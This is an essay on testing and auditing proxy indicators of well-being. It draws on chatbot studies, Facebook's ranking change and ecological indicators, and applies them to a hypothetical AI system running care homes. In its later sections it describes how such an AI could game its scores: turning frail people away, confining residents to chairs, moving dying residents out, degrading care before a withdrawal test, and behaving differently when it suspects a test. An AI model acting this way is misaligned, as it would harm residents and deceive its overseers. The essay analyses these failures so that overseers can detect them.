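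Comparisons between the randomly assigned groups are better evidence, and the effects were small. After adjusting for time spent, people who used either voice were 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than those who typed. People assigned to discuss personal topics were 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The adjustment weakens the comparison of voice and text because the voices led people to spend longer with the chatbot, averaging about six minutes a day with the expressive voice and four with text.

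#### Evidence of benefits

Some studies have found that chatbots help. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people talked to a companion chatbot every day for a week and were less lonely after each session than before it. Loneliness also fell in a control group that didn't use the chatbot, which the researchers attributed to taking part in a week-long study. On most days, though, people who had talked to the chatbot were less lonely than the control group. This is good evidence of brief relief, but we can learn little from it about long-term effects.

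Therapy chatbots have had more impressive results. In 2025 Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College reported a trial of Therabot, a chatbot they had built to treat depression, anxiety and eating disorders. They randomly assigned 210 adults with these problems to use it for four weeks or to join a waiting list. Symptoms improved considerably more among those who used it. Staff supervised the conversations, and comparison with a waiting list can exaggerate the benefit because people on the list know they are getting no treatment. But the researchers measured symptoms directly instead of assuming that people who kept using Therabot were getting better.

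Longer trials of general chatbots have been less encouraging. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who chatted with Replika, a popular companion app, with people who played word games. After three weeks, the researchers found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. Sharma and colleagues cite two other randomized trials that found no lasting benefit to well-being from sustained use.

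Together, the trials suggest that a few minutes a day with a chatbot does most adults neither much good nor much harm over a few weeks. They don't show what happens over years, and they can't rule out serious harm to a small number of people, since a trial of a thousand is unlikely to include many who are close to a crisis.

#### Young people who use AI as a friend

Cheng and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they had serious conversations with an AI instead of a person, and nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked one for relationship advice. If a survey found that young people who use AI as a friend are lonelier than others, it would not show why.

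AI friends could make young people lonelier, or lonely young people could be more likely to look for an AI friend. Something else, such as moving to a new town, could also lead to both. Suppose 200 of 1,000 teenagers are lonely. Half of the lonely ones make friends with an AI, and so do a quarter of the other 800. A third of the teenagers with AI friends would then be lonely, compared with a seventh of those without, and this correlation would appear even if the AI friends made no one lonelier.

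| | AI friend | No AI friend |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | 300 | 700 |
| Lonely, if AI friends have no effect | 100 (33%) | 100 (14%) |
| Lonely, if AI friends cure a fifth of the lonely teenagers who use them | 80 (27%) | 100 (14%) |

In the last row, AI friends only do good, yet the teenagers who have them are almost twice as likely to be lonely as those who don't. A steward that saw only these percentages might take away something that was helping. It might just as easily keep something harmful, because the survey result would be the same if AI friends were making some teenagers lonely. Ibrahim and colleagues make a similar point about surveys that link frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression.

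### Facebook's switch to "meaningful social interactions"

If approval and engagement are poor proxies, a company could choose one that is closer to well-being. Facebook tried this in January 2018. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said research suggested that people benefit from using social media to connect with those they care about, but that passively reading or watching may not be as good for them. Facebook therefore changed how it ranked posts in the News Feed, the stream of posts each user sees. Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, described the aim in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* as more connecting with people and less "consuming media in isolation".

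Facebook seemed willing to lose some of its users' time when it changed its news feed. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Facebook overhauls news feed to prioritise family and friends* reports that Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on Facebook but thought the time would be more valuable. The company also had a commercial motive. Internal documents that The Wall Street Journal described in 2021 show that people had been commenting and posting less, and that Facebook hoped to reverse this.

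A computer can't measure how meaningful an interaction is, so Facebook used a points system. According to The Wall Street Journal, a like was worth 1 point, a reaction such as the angry face was worth 5, and a substantial comment was worth 30. The total also depended on how closely the people were connected, which this example ignores. Suppose a photograph of a new baby gets 100 likes and two substantial comments, for 160 points. An unfair accusation against a politician gets 20 likes, 20 angry faces and ten substantial comments from people arguing, for 420 points, although few people would call the argument meaningful.

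Facebook's researchers soon warned that misinformation and hostile posts were especially common among the posts people shared most. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had become more negative because attacks now did better. One party in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from 50 to 80 percent negative.

This is a clear case of Goodhart's law. Comments between friends had been a sign of connection before Facebook began promoting whatever drew comments. Afterward, the number of comments also reflected how well a post provoked people, which is a causal failure. It was also an adversarial failure, because the political parties had their own aims and adapted to the ranking.

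The Washington Post reported in 2021 that Facebook had cut the weight of the angry-face reaction to zero the previous year. The company's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active as before. This is good evidence that the weight on anger had caused some of the harm.

The evidence about users themselves is weaker. Facebook said that its ranking was not the source of the world's divisions, and one large experiment gives that claim some support. Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Facebook's parent company, switched some users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent less time on Facebook, but their political attitudes hardly changed. But three months is short, and most people's opinions were already settled. Facebook had said it cared about people's well-being, yet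 neither the leaked documents nor this experiment shows whether the 2018 change made their lives better or worse overall.

### Promises about the long term

After withdrawing the flattering update, OpenAI said that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily and to block future releases over problems such as sycophancy, even when A/B tests looked good. In August 2025 it added that it judged ChatGPT less by time spent than by whether people had done what they came to do. It still tracked how many people returned each day, week or month, which it regarded as a sign that ChatGPT was useful.

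Retention remained a commercial goal. The New York Times investigation reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a target of raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. A company can want both safety and growth, but such a target gives staff a reason to restore whatever had kept users coming back.

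In its published principles for Claude, revised in January 2026, Anthropic says that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend who cares about someone is engaging. People return to such a friend because the friend improves their lives, not because they feel compelled to. This goal is sensible, but a count of returning users doesn't show why they return. Anthropic also acknowledges that its safeguards mostly examine one exchange at a time and can miss patterns that develop over many conversations.

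Long-term satisfaction should be a better proxy than a click, because it gives people time to discover that the advice was bad. It would probably catch the regretted messages that Sharma and colleagues describe, but it is less likely to catch harm that people never recognise. A woman who has come to believe, with a chatbot's encouragement, that her family is spying on her may be just as grateful to the chatbot a year later.

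## Testing an indicator before use and auditing it afterwards

OpenAI and Facebook changed products that huge numbers of people used before learning that their measures of success were misleading. Ecologists can sometimes find such faults earlier by testing an indicator on a simulated ecosystem, where they know the exact number of animals. People are harder to simulate than fish, but an AI steward's overseers could test indicators of human flourishing in a similar way, though this is an inference from the ecological work.

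Suppose a company puts an AI system in charge of 40 homes for the elderly, with 50 residents in each. The system decides on staffing, meals, activities, medical visits and admissions. The company scores it on the share of residents who survive the year and on how satisfied residents say they are, from 0 to 10. Both measures are sensible, but hospitals and chatbot companies have raised their scores on similar measures without helping their patients or users.

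### Simulated ecosystems

Fulton, Fuller and colleagues (2004), in *Ecological Indicators of the Ecosystem Effects of Fishing*, built computer models of two marine ecosystems off south-eastern Australia, one a large bay and the other a region stretching from the coast to the open ocean. Their test had four steps:

1. Run the model with a particular pattern of fishing and record what really happens to each group of animals.
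2. Generate the data that fishing boats and research surveys would supply.
3. Calculate the indicator from those data alone.
4. Compare its trend with the true one.

They repeated this under different patterns of fishing, pollution and warming, and called an indicator robust if it reliably tracked the truth under all of them. Simple measures of the whole community, such as the relative mass of different groups of animals, did best. Indicators that needed a lot of data or several stages of modelling were less reliable because errors built up.

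No single indicator detected every effect of fishing. Fulton and colleagues recommend tracking both fast-breeding groups, which can give early warning, and slow-changing ones such as sharks and seabirds, which reflect widespread long-term damage. In the homes, how much residents eat could change within days, while their strength and friendships might take a year or more to decline.

An indicator that fails in a simulation is very unlikely to work with real data, which are usually worse. Passing is weaker evidence, because a simulation contains only the processes its builders thought of.

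*Making Robust Policy Decisions Using Global Biodiversity Indicators* (Nicholson, Collen and colleagues, 2012) tested whether the Living Planet Index would reflect the effects of a policy. The study used ten models of marine food webs to simulate an end to bottom trawling, in which boats drag nets along the sea floor. After 30 simulated years, total vertebrate mass had risen 2.0 percent, but the index had fallen 1.3 percent.

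Seabirds were largely responsible. They made up 36 percent of the species in the index's data for these seas, and in several models they declined because they lost the fish that trawlers had been throwing overboard. In the Mediterranean, the data included 16 bird species but no rays, which more than doubled in the model. The index correctly showed that some seabirds had declined, but a government that used it to judge the whole sea might have rejected a policy that helped most of the animals there.

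The Red List Index did better in a second test, on 53 species of large African mammals. Enlarging reserves achieved almost nothing if the animals inside kept declining, and the index correctly ranked better management of existing reserves above enlargement. The percentage of land under protection would have ranked enlargement higher.

But when Nicholson and colleagues simulated no change in policy, the Red List Index fell and then rose, although the species were not recovering. The Red List criteria cover only a limited period, usually the past 10 to 20 years for these species, so the steepest declines eventually dropped out of the calculation. An indicator can therefore be good for choosing between policies but bad for judging whether things are improving, so overseers should test it for the use they have in mind.

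They should also find out how much the indicator moves when the steward does nothing. *Neutral theory reveals the challenge of bending the curve* describes simulations in which animals are born, die and migrate at random. Neither the Living Planet Index nor the Red List Index stayed stable, even though no threat or conservation programme affected the animals.

### Mean trophic level

The history of one fisheries indicator shows what can happen when testing comes late. An animal's trophic level is its position in the food chain, from 1 for microscopic algae to about 4 for large predators such as tuna. In 1998 researchers reported that the average trophic level of the world's catch was falling by 0.1 per decade, and concluded that fishing fleets were depleting the top predators and moving down the food chain. The Convention on Biological Diversity, the treaty under which governments set biodiversity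 targets, then chose this average as its main marine indicator.

It was easy to calculate because countries already kept catch records. *Bending the curve of biodiversity loss requires a ‘satnav’ for nature* notes that data collected for other purposes have also strongly shaped many biodiversity indicators.

Twelve years after the original paper, Branch, Watson and colleagues published the first large-scale test, *The trophic fingerprint of marine fisheries* (2010). They simulated four patterns of fishing in models of 25 ecosystems. When fleets took predators first, the catch's average fell, as the theory predicted. When fleets fished every species harder and harder, the average hardly changed, although many species collapsed.

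They then compared catches with 29 long-term research surveys, which sample the fish in the sea rather than those fleets choose to catch. In 13 of the 29 comparisons, the two averages tended to move in opposite directions. The University of Washington's *Scientists question widely adopted indicator of fisheries health* (2010) quotes Branch saying that applying the indicator to a single ecosystem is like "flipping a coin".

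In the Gulf of Thailand, the average trophic level of the catch rose continuously, which should have been a good sign, while fish at every level declined tenfold. The average rose because fleets had started with mussels and shrimps, which were easy to reach and profitable, and moved on to predators later, so it reflected the fleets' choices more than the state of the sea.

The satisfaction score in the homes has a similar weakness, because it covers only residents who can answer the survey. In a home of 50, perhaps 20 have dementia too advanced to answer. If the AI moves staff from those 20 to the other 30, average satisfaction will rise while the people who most need care get less of it.

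### Simulating the steward too

Testing an indicator on its own leaves out how the steward will respond to it. Fisheries scientists include this response in a method called management strategy evaluation, which South Africa first used to choose rules for its anchovy catch. The International Whaling Commission has used it since the late 1980s.

*Management strategy evaluation* (Punt, Butterworth and colleagues, 2014) explains the method. Managers first decide what they want, such as large catches, steady catches and a healthy stock of fish. Scientists build several models, because nobody is sure how the real sea works, and try each proposed rule in every model. The model produces data, the rule sets a catch limit from the data, and fishing at that limit changes the stock and therefore the next year's data. After many simulated years, the managers compare how well each rule has met their aims.

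Simulations without this feedback exaggerate the risk to fish, because real managers would respond to bad news by cutting the catch. For an AI steward that is rewarded for raising a number, leaving out the feedback could instead hide the risk, because the AI might respond to a low score by finding a shortcut.

Here are four things the AI might do in a simulated home. At the start, half the residents are frail, with a 70 percent chance of surviving the year and an average satisfaction of 6. The other half have a 90 percent chance of surviving the year and an average satisfaction of 8.

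| What the AI does | Survival | Satisfaction | What really happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 80% | 7.0 | No change |
| Adds night staff | 83% | 7.2 | Residents are better off |
| Keeps residents in their chairs to prevent falls | 83% | 7.0 | They lose strength and freedom, and learn to expect less |
| Cuts the share of frail residents to 20% through admissions | 86% | 7.6 | Nobody gets better care, and frail people lose places |

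The AI would get its best score by turning frail people away. The company could fix this by adjusting both measures for residents' health on arrival, much as American regulators adjusted expected deaths after transplants. Even then, the AI would score nearly the same whether it added night staff or kept residents in their chairs, so the company would also need to measure how much residents move about, and then run the simulation again.

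The company could also have an AI system search the simulation for any strategy that raises the score while residents do worse. The search would find more shortcuts than people could think of, but only those that are possible in the simulation. If the simulation doesn't include sedatives, for example, the search won't reveal that the AI could drug residents to make them seem content.

Punt and colleagues recommend separating the roles of decision-makers, who choose the aims but don't settle scientific questions, and scientists, who don't make policy. For the homes, residents and their families could say what a good life there involves, and engineers could work out whether the score reflects it. Punt and colleagues also warn that a badly run evaluation is likely to be less useful than a conventional assessment, so a simulation is of little use if it only makes a weak indicator look scientific.

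### Five failures to test for

Conservation indicators have failed in ways that have close counterparts in the homes. The counterparts and most of the tests in this table are inferences.

| Failure in conservation | Counterpart in the homes | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A few records dominate an index, as one viper population did | A very small home drives the company's average | Recalculate without each home in turn |
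| Coarse categories hide large declines | Residents weaken a great deal but stay in the grade "needs some help" | Simulate a gradual decline and see how far it goes before the score moves |
| Inflated counts, as with the tigers at Sariska | The AI moves dying residents to hospital, so their deaths don't count against the home | Check the home's figures against public death records |
| A convenient baseline makes progress look better | The company compares this year with a year of severe flu | Fix the baseline in advance and recalculate with other years |
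| Animals survive but lose their role or culture | Residents are fed and content but no longer cook, garden or teach each other songs | Record what people do in an ordinary week, and compare it with a year earlier |

Recalculating an average with one group left out at a time takes little work and is often informative. Suppose satisfaction fell by 0.1 in nine homes with 60 residents each and rose by 2.0 in a tenth home with six residents. If the company gives every home equal weight, the average change is +0.11. Without the smallest home it is −0.1, so the apparent improvement came from six people.

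Branch and colleagues did the same with their data and found that anchoveta, South American sardine and Atlantic cod each substantially affected the global trend for catches. An earlier correction of anchoveta's estimated trophic level from 2.2 to 2.7 had changed that trend markedly. The MIT Media Lab team reran ImpactBench's comparisons of AI models, leaving out each component benchmark in turn. The broad groupings of models held, but some models with similar scores changed places.

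This test shows whether a result depends on a few cases, but it doesn't detect faults that affect every case. If the AI has persuaded residents in all 40 homes to expect less, satisfaction will look equally good whichever home the company leaves out.

### Measures the AI isn't rewarded for

Once the AI is running the homes, the company needs a way to tell whether a rising score still means better lives. It can use a held-out measure, an indicator that overseers keep back as a check and don't reward the AI for. Weight loss would be a good choice because residents who get poor food or little help with eating tend to lose weight, and the AI can't prevent that by flattering them or timing the survey well.

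For example, average satisfaction might rise from 7.0 to 7.8 in a year while the share of residents losing a worrying amount of weight rises from 10 to 18 percent. The weight loss doesn't prove that the AI has manipulated the satisfaction scores, since a stomach infection or frailer new residents could also explain it. But if contented residents used to eat well and no longer do, someone should find out why.

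The daily log of animal sightings at Sariska could have worked as a held-out measure if staff had kept it up. OpenAI's A/B test counted the same thumbs-up clicks that the company had rewarded, so it could not have worked as one.

Overseers also need data that the steward can't alter. Fulton and colleagues found great value in surveys that don't depend on fishing boats, and warned that catch data may show little until large changes have happened. In the homes, the AI manages the residents' records, so the auditors should get death records from the public register and have their own nurses weigh residents on unannounced visits. The auditors should also choose which residents to interview, and keep staff out of the room.

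When two measures disagree, the independent one is not always right, because its data can also have gaps. When cod collapsed off eastern Canada, the average for the catch dropped sharply, but research surveys hardly showed the shift from fish to invertebrates because their data left invertebrates out.

### Homes without the AI

Survival in the homes could also rise because the winter was mild, so the company needs to compare these homes with similar ones that have human managers.

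The company can make this comparison fair by drawing lots to decide which 20 homes get the AI first. Ruan and colleagues suggest something similar for offices, where units would adopt the system at different times over twelve months and those that start later would serve as a provisional comparison group. But those units stop being a comparison once they adopt the system, so some homes should keep human managers for several years, since a loss of strength or friendship may take that long to show.

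The auditors must also track every resident and count them in the group where they started, as the researchers did with the children in Bucharest. Otherwise the AI could improve its results by moving sick people to a home outside the trial.

Even this trial would be too small to show whether the AI is safe. With 1,000 residents in each group and survival of about 80 percent, chance could easily produce a difference of up to 3.5 percentage points in a year. The true uncertainty would be larger, because people in the same home share staff and infections. The AI could therefore cause 20 extra deaths per 1,000 residents without the trial showing a clear difference. Changes in weight, mobility and time spent alone would probably reveal harm sooner than deaths.

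### Setting floors

Here are Ruan and colleagues' five conditions for expanding an AI project. The accompanying results are invented to show how the AI in the homes could raise total flourishing and still fail.

| Test | Result after a year | Passed? |
|---|---|---|
| Flourishing has risen, compared with what would have happened otherwise | Total score is 2% higher than in homes without the AI | Yes |
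| No important dimension is below its minimum | 45% of residents choose when they get up; the minimum is 60% | No |
| No group has suffered an unacceptable loss | People with dementia spend two more hours a day alone | No |
| The result holds under different weights and measures | The gain disappears if freedom counts double | No |
| No feasible alternative does better | Nobody has tried spending the same money on more staff | Unknown |

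Ruan and colleagues say a company should test a redesigned system against the same baseline. The company running the homes should not set the minimums alone, because low minimums would save it money.

A minimum average can leave some people unprotected. The company might require an average of 60 minutes of conversation per resident each day. In a home of 50, the AI could meet this by giving 40 residents 75 minutes each and the other ten none. A minimum of 20 minutes for every resident would prevent that, but the auditors would need much more detailed records to enforce it.

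Floors also need checking more often than other measures, because the AI is likely to end up right at them.

### When to stop

Overseers who define failure only after seeing the results will be tempted to excuse poor ones. *Aiming Higher to Test a Bend in the Curve of Biodiversity Loss* (Attwood, Gregory and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for targets to halt wildlife decline. The researchers added eight years of simulated data with a known trend to real records of English species, then tested whether an index could detect that the decline had stopped.

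It worked fairly well for 39 bird species. For 39 species of butterflies and moths, whose numbers fluctuate much more, it sometimes strongly supported the wrong conclusion. When the simulated populations were growing by 1 percent a year, it gave a probability of 5 percent or less that the decline had stopped in 19 of 50 runs. Later data could also reverse its conclusion about an earlier year.

Attwood and colleagues recommend using such simulations to set a threshold before the target year, so that nobody can pick a convenient one afterwards. They would treat the first result as interim until more data arrive. Waiting is reasonable for a wildlife target, but the company can't wait several years to find out whether residents are starving.

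A stopping rule for the homes has to balance false alarms against delay. Suppose 10 percent of residents, or five people in a home of 50, normally lose a worrying amount of weight in any three months. Chance alone would raise that number to ten or more about 2.5 percent of the time, so 40 homes would produce roughly one false alarm every three months. Replacing the AI each time would be disruptive. Waiting for a second bad result would prevent most false alarms, but would leave residents at risk for another three months if the problem was real.

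The company could use both thresholds. After one bad result, an outside doctor visits the home within a week and can put human managers in charge immediately. After two in a row, human managers take over regardless of what the doctor found and stay in charge until someone has explained the weight loss.

For fisheries, Punt and colleagues similarly recommend writing down in advance the "exceptional circumstances" in which managers may override a rule, and setting dates for formal reviews. American managers revised their rule for Pacific sardine after new data changed the estimated link between the environment and the number of young fish. In the homes, an epidemic that nobody had simulated would be a good reason to override the AI's plans. But neither the AI nor the company should be able to declare an exception alone, because either could then excuse any bad result as an exception.

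### If the AI withdrew

A stopping rule is useful only if people can manage without the AI. Overseers can check this by adapting the Green Status measure of conservation dependence to ask how residents would fare if the AI withdrew.

Suppose auditors score life in the homes from 0 to 100:

| Situation | Score |
|---|---|
| Homes run by the AI | 70 |
| Homes that have never had the AI | 60 |
| AI-run homes when the AI withdraws | 45 |

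The AI makes life 10 points better than if the home had never had it, but withdrawing it would make life 25 points worse. The extra 15 points reflect a lost ability to cope without it. Managers may have forgotten how to organise shifts, or the only record of what each resident needs may be in the AI. Residents may also have stopped doing things for themselves. An ordinary comparison with other homes would show the 10-point benefit but not this loss.

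Depending on something, such as insulin, is not bad in itself. Dependence becomes more worrying when the steward's care has made people less capable, and when they can't easily replace the steward. The company might then keep the AI running after it failed an audit, because turning it off would do more harm than leaving it on.

The auditors could test this by choosing one home at random and having human managers run it for two weeks, with a doctor on call and the AI ready to take over again. A trial this short could underestimate dependence, because staff would still be following the AI's plans, or overestimate it, because the managers might do much better after a month of practice. If the first trial did no serious harm, longer ones would help distinguish these two effects.

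The company should judge the AI by how well residents do during the withdrawal, not by how far their score drops. The AI could shrink the drop from 25 points to 10 by giving worse care beforehand, so that the score fell to 45 from 55 instead of from 70. The AI would then look less indispensable, but residents would be no better prepared to manage without it.

### Limits of audits

A held-out measure can become a target even if it never enters the AI's reward, because choosing among versions of the AI by their audit results also optimizes for the audit. Suppose the company tries 20 versions and keeps one that passes. If all 20 are bad and each has a 10 percent chance of passing by luck, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will pass.

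Auditors can reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts, or by publishing a long list of possible measures and choosing some at random each year. Keeping the whole list secret would prevent manipulation better, but then residents couldn't object to a bad measure.

Auditing also takes money and attention away from care. Jones, Collen and colleagues (2011), in *The why, what, and how of global biodiversity indicators*, warn that monitoring could absorb a large share of conservation funds, and argue that spending on it should depend on how much it would improve decisions. Weighing residents every month is probably worthwhile because someone would act on a fall in weight, but a 90-question survey that led to no change in their care would only tire them.

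Some things that matter in a home are hard to put into numbers, such as whether anyone there knows a resident well enough to notice that she is unusually quiet. Auditors can sit in the dining room for an afternoon, talk to families and write down what they find. Two auditors may disagree, and their accounts are hard to compare across 40 homes. But leaving such things out for that reason would repeat the mistake of relying on whatever is easy to count.

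Privacy limits the evidence further. Cameras in bedrooms would record every fall, but constant observation would make many residents' lives worse. Ruan and colleagues want workers' answers about their well-being to stay confidential, with employers seeing only grouped results. In a home with two residents who speak only Polish, even a grouped result could reveal what each of them said. Leaving small groups out of the published figures would protect their privacy but also make it easier to neglect them. Outside auditors could see the individual answers without passing them on to the company.

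AI models also increasingly suspect when they are being tested, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026. Good behaviour during an inspection is therefore weaker evidence of how the AI behaves the rest of the time. Year-round measures of what happens to residents are less vulnerable to this problem than staged tests.

AI companies have begun to accept outside audits for a different purpose, which is to monitor model safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies have until 31 December to hire the auditors, and standards for internal controls are due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

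The commitments announced so far concern model safety and the companies' control over their models, not the well-being of users. An auditor could confirm that a company follows its safety procedures without finding out whether its chatbot makes people lonelier. The January standards could require a check on users' well-being, but the announced task of monitoring model safety doesn't clearly call for one.

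The auditors' independence is another open question. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Her company sells AI audits, so she has an interest in the answer, but the tiger census at Sariska shows why the question matters. If the company running the homes can choose its auditors, pay them and replace them after a bad report, the auditors too will have a reason to prefer a flattering number.
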